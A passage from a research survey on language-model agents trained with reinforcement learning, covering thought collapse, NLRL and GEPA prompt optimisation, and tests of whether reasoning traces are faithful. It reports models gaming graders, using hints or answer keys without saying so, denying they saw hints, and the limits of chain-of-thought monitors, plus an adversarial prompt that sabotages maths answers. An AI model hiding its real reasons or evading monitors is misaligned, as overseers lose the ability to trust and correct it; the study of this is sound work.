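| Training step | Bandit | Reversed bandit | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.0 | 68.8 | 307.1 |
| 100 | 25.6 | 33.7 | 104.6 |
| 200 | 17.6 | 30.7 | 89.5 |

A shorter thought may simply contain less padding, so the researchers also trained agents without thoughts. On the new pair of professions, the agent with thoughts succeeded 100% of the time and the one without 81%. On the reversed task, the rates were 68% and 56%. In Sokoban, they were nearly equal, at 21.5% and 20.7%. When the researchers changed the puzzle's vocabulary, the agent without thoughts did better, succeeding 26.2% of the time compared with 18.8% for the agent with thoughts. By the end of training, the thoughts seem to have contributed little to the agent's success in Sokoban.

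Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is that the reward arrives late and depends only on the final result. An agent that succeeds through lucky trial and error therefore earns the same reward as one that reasons soundly, and they found incoherent or invented thoughts in episodes that scored highly. They also saw agents start repeating the same phrases, often shortly before performance collapsed.

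Their main remedy for the collapse was to train only on the tasks whose results varied most between attempts. In FrozenLake, keeping the most variable half of the tasks prevented the collapse entirely under PPO. To keep the agent writing out its thoughts, they subtracted 0.1 from the reward when an answer lacked the required format. This ensures that the agent writes something in the space for a thought, but an empty remark meets the requirement as well as a useful one. They suggested improving the content with more detailed rewards, such as credit for partly correct work, but left this to future research.

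### Thoughts that ignore the situation

A follow-up by an overlapping group, *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), describes a loss of content that length does not measure. In template collapse, an agent writes varied, fluent thoughts that have little to do with the situation in front of it. Developers often watch for repetitive reasoning by measuring entropy, the amount of variety in the text. One equation shows why this can miss the problem:

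H(C) = I(S; C) + H(C | S)

H(C) is the total variety of the thoughts. The mutual information, I(S; C), is how much a thought reveals about the state that produced it. H(C | S) is the variety among thoughts written in the same state, and entropy monitoring normally tracks this part.

Suppose an agent meets four equally common situations and has two equally likely wordings of its thought for each. If all eight wordings are different, their total entropy is 3 bits, of which 2 identify the situation and 1 comes from the choice between wordings. If the agent uses the same two wordings everywhere, the total falls to 1 bit, all from that choice. The entropy within a situation, H(C | S), is 1 bit in both cases, so a monitor that tracks only this quantity would not detect that the thoughts no longer identify the situation.

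To estimate mutual information, the researchers calculate how likely the model would be to write each thought in response to every prompt in the batch. If the prompt that produced the thought usually gives it the highest probability, the thoughts depend on the situation. With 64 prompts and fully collapsed thoughts, the correct prompt would rank first only 1.56% of the time, by chance. During training, this measure fell before task performance did. Across runs, mutual information had a correlation of up to 0.39 with success, while entropy had a slightly negative correlation. Because 0.39 is only a moderate correlation, the measure is useful as a warning but can't reliably predict success.

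Wang and colleagues trace the collapse to tasks where every attempt earns nearly the same reward. The task reward then doesn't favor one thought over another. A penalty for moving away from the original model and a bonus for varied output still apply, but they affect all thoughts alike, whatever the situation. To test this, the researchers sorted tasks into four groups by how much their rewards varied and trained a separate agent on each. Both success and mutual information fell steadily from the most variable group to the least.

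They again address this by filtering the tasks. At each update they rank tasks by the variance of their rewards and keep the highest-ranked ones until these account for a set share of the total, such as 90%. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, this raised the best success rate in Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9% and in FrozenLake from 67.0% to 77.9%. It made almost no difference on two sets of mathematics problems where the model already succeeded more than 90% of the time. The method also loses its advantage when the environment is very random, because the rewards then vary through luck.

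High mutual information shows that the state affects the thought, but not that the thought affects the action. An agent could describe its surroundings accurately in every thought and still choose its moves without using the description, so this measure cannot replace tests of faithfulness.

### A driving model that has to match its words

Chen and colleagues' robot commander reasoned in text, but the controller received only the final command. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a driving model in which the car's movement depends more directly on the written reasoning. The model reads camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short explanation of what the car should do, and predicts the car's path for about the next six seconds. At a junction, for instance, it writes that the car is stopping because of a stop sign and other traffic, and that it will then continue straight.

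NVIDIA's researchers first trained the model to imitate 700,000 video clips annotated with explanations. Each explanation had to link a driving decision from a fixed list, such as yielding or changing lanes, to causes visible in the preceding two seconds. People wrote or checked roughly a tenth of the annotations, and models such as GPT-5 produced the rest. The annotators also saw the following six seconds, so they knew what the driver had done. The training texts are therefore after-the-fact explanations of other people's driving, unlike the thoughts in BabyAI, which came from the program that chose the actions.

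The explanations improved the predicted paths. In difficult scenes, each model predicted six paths, and the researchers measured the average distance between the closest one and the path the human driver took. The distance was 0.994 metres for a model trained on paths alone, 0.928 metres for one that also named its basic manoeuvres, and 0.868 metres for one that wrote full explanations. In simulated driving, the model that wrote explanations left the road 35% less often than the version without them and had 25% fewer close encounters, although this test used only 75 scenarios.

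Imitation left some explanations that contradicted the path. The researchers therefore added reinforcement learning with three rewards:

- A language model compares the explanation with the annotated one and scores it from 0 to 5.
- A simple program converts the path into manoeuvres, such as slowing gently or steering left, and gives 1 if they match the behaviour stated in the explanation and 0 if they do not.
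- A third score reflects the quality of the path, including its distance from the human driver's, collisions and jerky movement.

This training raised the judged quality of the reasoning by 45% and the agreement between reasoning and path by 37%. The training directly rewarded both of these, so the gains show that the rewards worked as intended but are weaker evidence of whether the explanations are true.

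The agreement score compares only the stated behaviour with the movement. If the model writes that it is stopping for a pedestrian and the car stops for a red light, the score is still 1. The reasoning-quality score may catch such an error, but only by comparing the text with an annotator's opinion of the cause. The path can also match the text without depending on it. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) says that the part of Alpamayo that draws the path has access to everything the language model has processed, including the images. Both the explanation and the path could therefore follow from the same picture of a stop sign. As with robot controllers, changing the text while keeping the scene the same would test whether the path depends on the text.

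### Whether developers grade the reasoning

NVIDIA deliberately graded its model's reasoning. OpenAI has a policy against doing this when it trains its reasoning models, because a model rewarded for its written thoughts may learn to write whatever the grader scores highly. For example, if the grader penalized thoughts about cheating, the model could stop writing them and continue to cheat.

The policy has been hard to follow. OpenAI built a system to scan its past training runs and found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning in some of them, including runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* ("CoT" means chain of thought), the graders were language models that read transcripts of an agent's work and produced scores that fed into its reward, and in the affected runs the transcripts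 included the agent's reasoning.

Anthropic has disclosed similar errors, which Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects from the company's documents. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the technical report published with the model) described an error that exposed reasoning to the training signal in a small number of episodes, mostly near the end of training. A later risk update for Claude Mythos reported another error that had exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the reward function. This error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after finding the first error.

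Exposure does not prove damage, since a grader may see the reasoning and still base its score on the result. But both companies discovered their errors only after the fact, so a developer's statement that it does not grade reasoning is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had published no statement on whether they trained on the content of their models' reasoning.

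Reward can also change the reasoning when no grader reads it. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models increasingly wrote about how a task was graded or supervised during some of their reward training. Training can reinforce a thought about the grader, like any other thought, if it leads to an action that scores well.

A developer that doesn't grade an agent's reasoning can't use rewards like NVIDIA's to keep that reasoning informative. The developer can still filter tasks as *RAGEN-2* does, because that method selects tasks by how much their results vary and doesn't score the reasoning.

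## Agents that evaluate and improve their behaviour in words

A reward measures how well an attempt went but doesn't identify which step was at fault or what would have worked better, so an agent that learns from reward alone has to find better actions by trial and error. A written evaluation can include the reason for a failure and a suggested correction, and a language model can use both. In *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the main parts of reinforcement learning around such evaluations. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024) developed the method, known as NLRL, in a longer paper with the same title, revised in 2025.

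### Values written as text

NLRL replaces the ordinary value function with a language value function, which describes what is likely to follow and whether it is good. It also pairs each of the other parts of reinforcement learning with a task for a language model:

| Ordinary reinforcement learning | NLRL |
|---|---|
| The policy gives each action a probability | A model writes a thought, then an action |
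| The value function estimates the return | A model writes an evaluation of the likely futures |
| Addition joins the reward to the discounted value of the next state | G₂ merges a description of the step with the evaluation of the next state |
| Averaging combines the possible actions and outcomes | G₁ summarises several such texts in one |
| The agent picks the action with the highest value | An improvement step, I, compares the evaluations and explains its choice |

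The Bellman equation for the corridor took the maximum over actions. To evaluate a policy that may not be the best one, an agent averages over the actions that the policy takes. The two versions of that equation are:

V(s) = average over a and s′ of [ r + γ · V(s′) ]

V_L(s) = G₁ over a and s′ of { G₂( d(s, a, r, s′), V_L(s′) ) }

Here d describes one step in words, giving the state, action, reward and next state. G₁ and G₂ are prompts to a language model. Feng and colleagues suggest that even the discount γ has a loose counterpart, since a summary tends to drop details about the distant future.

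### One position in numbers and in words

In this game of tic-tac-toe it is O's turn, and the numbers mark empty squares:

| O | X | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | O | 6 |
| 7 | X | 9 |

Playing 9 completes a diagonal and wins at once. Playing 3 wins a turn later, because X cannot block both 7 and 9. Suppose the policy plays each of these moves half the time and always completes a line at the next opportunity. A win earns a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. The sentences in the last column illustrate what a language model might write.

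| Operation | Numbers | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate 9 | 1 + 0 = 1 | "9 completes the diagonal and wins now." |
| Evaluate 3 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | "3 wins next turn, since X can't block both 7 and 9." |
| Combine them | (1 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.95 | "O is winning. 9 ends the game at once and 3 delays it." |

Unlike the number 0.95, the summary shows which move was better. To improve the policy, an ordinary agent picks the move with the higher value, 1 rather than 0.9, while NLRL has a language model choose by comparing both evaluations.

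Feng and colleagues published what their models wrote about this position. Early in training, the evaluations of moves 3, 4, 7 and 9 all ended with a score of 0.9, and the model that compared them chose 7. Three of the four evaluations placed an X on square 3, which was empty. By the end of training, the policy suggested only 9, so the comparison step had one move to choose from, and the evaluation of that move correctly recorded an immediate win. Each evaluation also ends with a number that the comparison step can use, so the method is not purely verbal.

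### The full training loop

For tic-tac-toe, Feng and colleagues combined these parts into an actor-critic method. Two models with 8 billion parameters served as the policy and the value function, and a 70-billion-parameter model did the summarising and comparing. Each round has five steps:

1. The policy plays 512 games.
2. For each position and move in those games, the system plays five games to the end from that point. The large model summarises them in a written evaluation.
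3. The value model learns to write the same evaluation from the position and move alone.
4. The policy suggests ten moves for each position, often with repeats. The value model evaluates the distinct ones, and the large model compares the evaluations and writes a thought and a choice.
5. The policy learns to write the same thought and choice from the position alone.

Step 2 summarises complete games, so it needs only G₁. The Breakthrough experiment described below uses a lookahead of a few moves, with G₂ adding the evaluation of the position reached. Both small models learn by imitating text, and the reward affects their weights only through the record of who won.

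The loop needed two safeguards. The value model produced unfounded evaluations of moves it had not seen, so Feng and colleagues limited the comparison step to moves that the policy was likely to make. The value model also forgot positions from a few rounds earlier, so they mixed in training data from the last three rounds.

Once trained, the policy plays without using the value model. Like PLLB's rules, the written evaluations shaped the policy, but deleting them would not change its next move. In the maze experiment, which had no training, the language model read the evaluations before every step, so they were part of each decision.

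### Four tasks

| Task and measure | Comparison | NLRL |
|---|---|---|
| "Double T" maze, average reward | −27.29 | −11.19 |
| "Medium" maze, average reward | −27.05 | −12.23 |
| Breakthrough, accuracy in judging who is ahead | 0.61 | Over 0.85 |
| Tic-tac-toe, win rate against random play | About 0.4 before training | About 0.9 |
| FrozenLake, learning curves | RAGEN learned more slowly and sometimes got worse | Faster and steadier |

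GPT-4o-mini chose moves in the mazes with no training. Compared with choosing directly, writing an evaluation of each move without looking ahead raised its reward to −18.33 in the first maze and lowered it to −33.57 in the second, although the second figure varied widely. The reliable gains came from simulating each move eight times, three steps ahead, and summarising the results. Feng and colleagues did not test numerical averages of the same simulations, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of words from the benefit of looking ahead.

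Breakthrough is a board game in which each side tries to get a pawn to the far row. Here the 8-billion-parameter model learned only to evaluate positions, using games played by a strong search program. It was more accurate than every untrained model, including the 70-billion-parameter one that wrote its training texts. The accuracy figure covers only the one-line verdict on who is ahead in each evaluation, not the tactics or suggested moves.

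In tic-tac-toe, the trained policy also beat GPT-4o and a version of the 8-billion-parameter model trained with PPO. The PPO agent picked one of nine squares directly and had no larger model to advise it, so it differed from the trained policy in more than the form of its evaluations.

In FrozenLake, NLRL was compared with RAGEN, the method of Wang and colleagues whose agents' thoughts got shorter during training. NLRL did better on both ordinary and slippery ice, with almost the same settings as in tic-tac-toe. But the prompt for its evaluator explained how to score a position by its distance from the goal, which may be part of the reason NLRL learned faster.

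The method takes a lot of computation. If a player makes about four moves per game, each round of tic-tac-toe training needs about 10,000 extra games, all of which the large model must process. Yet tic-tac-toe has at most 19,683 board arrangements, few enough for an ordinary Q-learning table. In the mazes, a single step with eight simulations per move takes about 37 calls to the language model. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that NLRL takes far more time than ordinary methods with small networks, and that they have barely explored continuous actions such as a robot's movements.

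### The thoughts that remain after training

Feng and colleagues also compared what the FrozenLake agents wrote. They trained three language models with RAGEN, and the thoughts of all three lost content. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters began by explaining that it should go up for safety and then right towards the goal, but late in training it wrote "My thoughts are to go to the goal". After NLRL training, the same model compared the available moves one by one, mentioned a nearby hole and planned a way round it. It had also corrected its initial mistake of proposing to move down towards a goal that was above it.

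The difference comes largely from what each method trains. RAGEN rewards success, so the agent's thoughts can get shorter without penalty. NLRL trains the policy to reproduce long comparisons word by word, so the policy learns to write them.

The models' explanations are less dependable than they look. The Llama model learned to cite evaluations it was not given. It justified moving up by citing "the evaluations of the next board positions", but the policy receives only the board and the available moves. It also explained a score of +5 as meaning one square closer to the goal, although the evaluator's prompt reserved that score for reaching the goal. The trained Breakthrough model likewise appealed to "look-ahead variations" when given only a board to evaluate. These explanations may still reflect something the models learned about the positions, but they describe the evidence behind the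 choice inaccurately.

### What replaces the guarantee of convergence

Repeated numerical Bellman updates lead to the right values from any starting point. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this to a property called contraction. If T is one round of updates and Q₁ and Q₂ are any two tables of values, then:

largest gap between T(Q₁) and T(Q₂) ≤ γ × largest gap between Q₁ and Q₂

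With γ at 0.9, two tables that differ by at most 1 differ by at most 0.9 after one round, 0.35 after ten and 0.005 after fifty. So only one table can stay the same under the updates, and every starting table approaches it. This convergence is guaranteed for exact updates, so an agent that approximates its values with a neural network may not converge.

There is no obvious way to measure the gap for written evaluations, and nothing forces a language model to narrow it. Feng and colleagues said in the first paper that their equations were analogies, not derivations, and the 2025 revision still lists a theoretical foundation as future work. They did show the analogy holding in a simple case, a four-by-four grid with goals in two opposite corners. Information about the goals spread outwards by one square per round, and the evaluation of a third corner settled by the fourth round.

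A Breakthrough example from Feng and colleagues shows how the operation can go wrong. White's pawn on d3 cannot move to d4 because a black pawn is there and pawns capture only diagonally. The large model received two sequences of likely moves. In one, the black pawn later leaves d4, and the evaluation of that later board recommends advancing from d3 to d4. The merged evaluation recommends the same move on the current board, where it is illegal. A numerical update shrinks an error in the next state's value by a factor of γ. Here, a sensible suggestion about a later board became an error when the model copied it to an earlier one. The value model trains on texts of this kind.

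A related error occurred in the maze experiment, where the agent stood between walls above and below it. Without simulations, the model overlooked the lower wall and approved moving down. When given simulations, it noticed that the move was blocked but still judged it favourable, because some of the random moves that followed had brought the agent closer to the goal. In FrozenLake, a comparison from late in training placed the goal in the top left corner and the player in the bottom right, when the goal was in the third column and the player was at the bottom left. The chosen move, up, was still reasonable, so the policy learned a good action along with a false description of the board.

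*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial substitute for the guarantee. Its theorem states that, once the critic has converged, a more favourable written evaluation always corresponds to a higher true value. The theorem assumes that the model can represent the information that determines reward and that the merging step combines this information correctly. It does not show that training will make the critic converge. To prove that the policy becomes optimal, Hong and colleagues also assume a perfect improvement step, which they concede is a strong assumption.

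### Written evaluations on harder tasks

In Hong and colleagues' method, NLAC, a language model predicts a short description of what will happen after an action. To avoid summarising many complete playouts, the system takes one real step, merges it with the model's description of what follows, and trains the model to predict the merged text. The model uses these descriptions to critique the action and then rewrites it based on the critique. The system trains the policy on the rewritten version. NLAC rewrites actions because an agent that replies in sentences has too many possible actions to compare one by one.

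They also compared NLRL with standard methods on harder tasks. In 20 Questions, the agent must guess a hidden object. In τ-bench, it talks to customers and changes a database to handle their requests. The table shows success rates for a model with 32 billion parameters.

| Method | 20 Questions | Retail service | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 24.0% | 52% | 41% |
| GRPO | 25.6% | 49% | 39% |
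| NLRL | 31.8% | 44% | 31% |
| NLAC | 32.1% | 56% | 43% |

NLRL did well at 20 Questions but fell behind both numerical methods in customer service, even though it used five times as many attempts per update. NLAC kept the advantage in 20 Questions and slightly outperformed PPO in the other two tasks. With a 7-billion-parameter model, NLAC had a larger lead in retail service, 42% to PPO's 31%.

Hong and colleagues also measured how well the critiques predicted success by having another language model convert each one into a probability. On retail tasks, the critiques explained 33% of the variation in results, up from 18% before training but below the 41% explained by an ordinary numerical critic that learned from the same games. The text seems to help because the policy can use it to rewrite its actions. The version of NLAC that did so scored 56% in retail service, compared with 51% for a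 version that used critiques only to pick the best of several actions.

### Policies stored as prompts

NLRL and NLAC store lessons in a network's weights. An agent can instead keep its lessons as text that a model with fixed weights reads before acting. Reflexion, which Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an early example. After an attempt, a language model uses the feedback to write tips for itself, which go into its prompt for the next attempt. Reflexion therefore suits tasks that an agent can retry, such as a puzzle, better than tasks it can't, such as a conversation with a customer who has already received the wrong refund.

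*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of reflection to search for prompts that work across a whole task. It begins with a short prompt. In each cycle, it runs a prompt on a few training problems and collects the model's reasoning, the score and any written feedback, such as compiler error messages. A language model reads this, diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same problems, GEPA adds it to a pool and tests it on a larger validation set.

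GEPA chooses the next prompt to revise from those with the best score on at least one validation problem, favouring prompts that lead on many. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore stay in the search if it has solved a problem the others have not. Across four tasks, this rule led to an average score of 61.3, compared with 54.9 when the search always revised the prompt with the best average.

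Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, which adjusted the model's weights. Both used Qwen3 8B, and GRPO had 24,000 attempts per task.

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
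| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA outperformed GRPO on five of the six tasks, most clearly where the model had to search through documents. The 35-fold reduction in attempts that Agrawal and colleagues highlight comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts. Over the complete runs, it used about a sixth as many attempts as GRPO. GRPO training often involves hundreds of thousands of attempts, so the comparison is mainly about learning from few attempts. GEPA also didn't reliably improve the small models in Ray and Goyal's text games, which suggests that it needs a model that can diagnose its own failures.

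### Using text and reward together

*LANPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses written lessons to guide what a model tries and numerical reward to adjust its weights. Simple ways of combining the two failed. When the model could see the correct answer to a training problem, its training scores rose sharply but its test scores did not improve, because it was copying the answer. When it saw solutions to other problems, it learned to ignore them and answer directly.

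LANPO therefore has the model criticise its own earlier attempts without learning whether they were right. It also draws lessons from other problems, but retrieves only similar problems and condenses their solutions into general principles and common mistakes. On four sets of mathematics problems, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO averaged 62.3%. Models trained with one kind of lesson or the other averaged 64.0% and 64.9% with no lessons in the prompt. The version that practised self-criticism reached 67.8% when it could also criticise and revise its answers during the test. The model therefore stored some of what it learned in its weights, where nobody can read it, but gained some of the benefit only by writing out criticism and revisions as it answered.

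*Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (Sayana, Todi and Jash, 2026), a successor to GEPA, trains a model to write the prompts. The prompt-writer is a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the worker is the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose weights stay fixed. The prompt-writer receives a reward when the worker succeeds. It can also consult a store of earlier prompts, with their scores and written criticisms. In the first task below, the worker must find the first mistake in an argument about matching brackets, and in the second it must deduce who is lying.

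| Task | Starting prompt | GEPA | Trained prompt-writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket matching | 63.3% | 79.2% | 91.3% |
| Web of Lies | 52.5% | 67.5% | 90.1% |
| Ambiguous pronouns | 57.1% | 63.9% | 65.4% |
| Retail service, simplified | 73.9% | 82.6% | 91.3% |
| Airline service, simplified | 65.3% | 79.2% | 83.3% |

Each of the three reasoning tasks had fewer than 50 test problems, so the small lead on pronouns could be due to chance. The store of criticisms mainly saved time. On bracket matching, training took 102 steps with the store and 195 without it, and the final scores differed by less than 3 points. Sayana and colleagues did not use the store for Web of Lies or customer service.

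This design resembles a latent language policy, with the prompt-writer as instructor and the worker as executor, but only the instructor learns, which should limit semantic drift. In the signalling game, the instructor's rate of change was θ_E − ½, so if θ_E stays fixed above ½, the instructor always moves towards the ordinary use of the words. Sayana and colleagues found that the prompts did stay clear throughout. But if a worker responds oddly to a phrase, the prompt-writer will learn from reward to use the phrase for that odd effect.

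### What a readable prompt leaves hidden

GEPA keeps everything the system learns in the prompt, so a person can read all of it, compare versions and delete a line they disagree with. For HotpotQA, the starting prompt contained only a request for a search query. The final one included an explanation that the first search usually covers only one part of the question, and an instruction to target what is missing in the next query. For instance, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region. For the bracket task, the trained prompt-writer wrote an instruction to distrust the supplied argument and work through the brackets independently.

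The prompt accounts for only a small part of the performance, however. Qwen3 8B averaged 45.2 with its short starting prompts, and GEPA's detailed prompts added 9.6 points. The rest came from abilities in the model's weights, including recognising what is "missing" from a search result.

The effect of a prompt also depends on the model that receives it. The prompt for bracket matching raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 63% to 91%, but raised the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro only from 72.5% to 80% and the weaker Flash-Lite from 42.5% to 47.5%. With the prompt, Flash overtook Pro. Other prompts transfer more evenly between models. Those that GEPA generated for Qwen3 8B improved GPT-4.1 Mini by 9.0 points on average, compared with 12.2 for prompts generated for GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

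A person reading a prompt may also misjudge which words matter, and may have to run the model to find out. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal, using it to find additions to a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at mathematics without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt still asked for an answer in the required format, but it also mentioned that honey never spoils, that the Nile is the longest river and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%. In most cases, the model ended its response with the answer placeholder instead of an actual answer.

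## Testing whether the text gives the real reasons

Agrawal and colleagues had to run GPT-5 Mini to learn how the lines about honey and dolphins affected its mathematics. Researchers who test faithfulness also have to run the agent. They change the text or the situation and compare what the agent does with what a reader of the text would expect.

### Three kinds of test

The most direct test changes the text and leaves everything else alone. Suppose the agent in the corridor is on square 2, writes "The reward is below me" and moves down. A researcher replaces the sentence with "The reward is above me" and lets the agent choose again. If it moves up, the sentence influences its actions. If it still moves down, it must be relying on something else, such as its view of the corridor. (The swapped instructors in MiniRTS were a variant of this test.)

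Tamera Lanham and colleagues applied the test to language models in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut reasoning traces short or inserted mistakes, and treated an unchanged answer as a sign that the model had written its reasoning to fit an answer it already had. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024), their measure of faithfulness rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. The later paper's title suggests another explanation for unchanged answers, that larger models can often answer without any reasoning. Damaging the reasoning would then change nothing, even if every sentence in it was true.

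An agent can also pass this test when its text is misleading. Once the pair in the signalling game has swapped the meanings of "red" and "blue", changing "push red" to "push blue" always switches the action from pushing the blue button to pushing the red one. The test should therefore check that the new action matches the new words. Another difficulty is that a model may correct a planted mistake as it continues the text.

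A different test changes the input and checks whether the text mentions the effect. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Jordan, who stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Asked why, a model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. The researcher then inserts one word, so that Jordan *secretly* stays late, and the model's answer changes to "to take credit". Nothing else changed, so the word caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. But the test covers only factors that someone thinks of inserting, so a model may mention every inserted word and still leave out a bias that nobody tested for.

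Researchers can also measure simulatability, which is how well a reader can use the agent's explanation to predict its behaviour in new situations. If the explanation is "I move towards the reward", the reader should predict that the agent will move up when the reward is at the top. The score needs a baseline of predictions made without the explanation, because the reader may guess correctly anyway. The score also depends on which situations the researchers choose, as the false explanation about warmth in the corridor showed.

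### Hints that models use without mentioning

Most of the evidence on reasoning traces comes from changing the input. Miles Turpin and colleagues established this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They changed prompts to favour a particular answer, for example by adding an authority's opinion. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning did not mention the changes to the prompts.

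In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues repeated the test on reasoning models, which are trained to write long traces before answering. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the trace mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omission. When a model learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, its traces mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

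Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave similar hints to 12 reasoning models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of five written hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to that answer, and its trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with almost no relation to size. The kind of hint made a large difference as well:

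| Source of the suggested answer | Share of traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The models' explanations mentioned hints most often when the hints involved breaking rules and least often when they involved social pressure. A monitor may therefore catch cheating more reliably than flattery.

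DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8% of cases, almost double the earlier figure. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The choice of judge greatly affects the measured rate. A second scoring method gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%, and a rate for Qwen3.5-27B of 98.9% instead of 68.3%.

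People who see only the final answer learn much less. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that use a hint in a question while denying that they saw one.

When a trace doesn't mention a hint, it may be incomplete rather than false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) measures the chance that at least one of several traces for the same question mentions the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance rose sharply with the number of traces, as it would if the opinion shaped the reasoning every time but the model only sometimes mentioned it. The chance hardly rose for hints in metadata. The study's automatic judge was also unreliable, since only 36% of the mentions it reported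 were real. Knowing that other traces might mention the hint is of limited use to someone overseeing an agent, who usually has one trace for each action.

### Reasoning that the task requires

Scott Emmons and colleagues take a more hopeful view in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They distinguish a trace that justifies an answer the model already has from one that carries out a calculation the model cannot do without writing. When the hint is a letter in an answer tag, a model can copy it in one pass through its network and need not write down that it did so. If following the hint takes several steps of calculation, the model has to write those steps in the trace.

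Their experiments used only Gemini models. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) repeated the test on 11 models from six families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The simple hint was a wrong answer in a tag beside the question. The complex hint was a formula such as (X + D) mod 4, with A standing for 0, B for 1 and so on. Here X is 23 and D is 3. Their sum, 26, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to option C. The researchers kept only questions the model could answer correctly, because a model that does not know the answer has more reason to take a hint.

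They measured how often a model followed the hint without acknowledging it, then subtracted how often it chose the same option with no hint. With simple hints, the difference was positive for all 11 models, from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell to 5 points for GPT-5.5 and to nearly zero for most of the others. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but it nearly always wrote out the calculation.

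This supports Emmons and colleagues, but the cause is uncertain. A model may ignore a complex hint because it cannot decode the hint without writing out its reasoning, or because writing down where a planted answer came from makes it less likely to use that answer. If the second explanation is right, a model rewarded in training for using hints might behave differently.

Dhoot and colleagues also measured how much each model needed its trace. They took its accuracy at decoding a hint with reasoning and subtracted its accuracy when it had to answer at once. The difference depended on both the model and the task. Most models needed written reasoning to decode hints that multiplied large numbers, but for Claude Opus 4.8 the difference was at most 0.12. These hints are easier than they look, because only the last two digits of each number affect the remainder after division by 4. Still, a stronger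 model may be able to do a calculation in a single pass even if a weaker one has to write it out.

Models usually wrote out the calculation even when they didn't need to. The rate at which they followed a complex hint without acknowledging it did not exceed 30% for any combination of model and hint type. This habit makes monitoring easier, but it could disappear in training because the task doesn't require it.

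OLMo 3's intermediate versions are public, and they show how training can affect this habit. After learning from demonstrations, the model followed simple hints 19% of the time and concealed this in about 43% of those cases. It often described the conflict openly, as in "I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why". After further training on preferences between answers, it followed 15% of hints and concealed this in 57% of those cases, sometimes by constructing an argument for the planted answer. Reinforcement learning then reduced hint-following to 10% without significantly changing the rate of concealment.

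### Influences that arrive through tools

These experiments put the hint beside the question, but an agent that reads email or searches files may be influenced by what it finds there. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models with public weights in this situation in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. One scenario concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The user's political leaning appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, and it is either summarized plainly or left for the model to infer from raw material such as emails.

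The researchers set a stricter standard than a mention. A trace can note that the user is conservative and then argue for the conservative position without recording any decision to adapt the answer. They count a trace as open only if it states that decision, and calculate:

unstated adoption = F × (1 − D)

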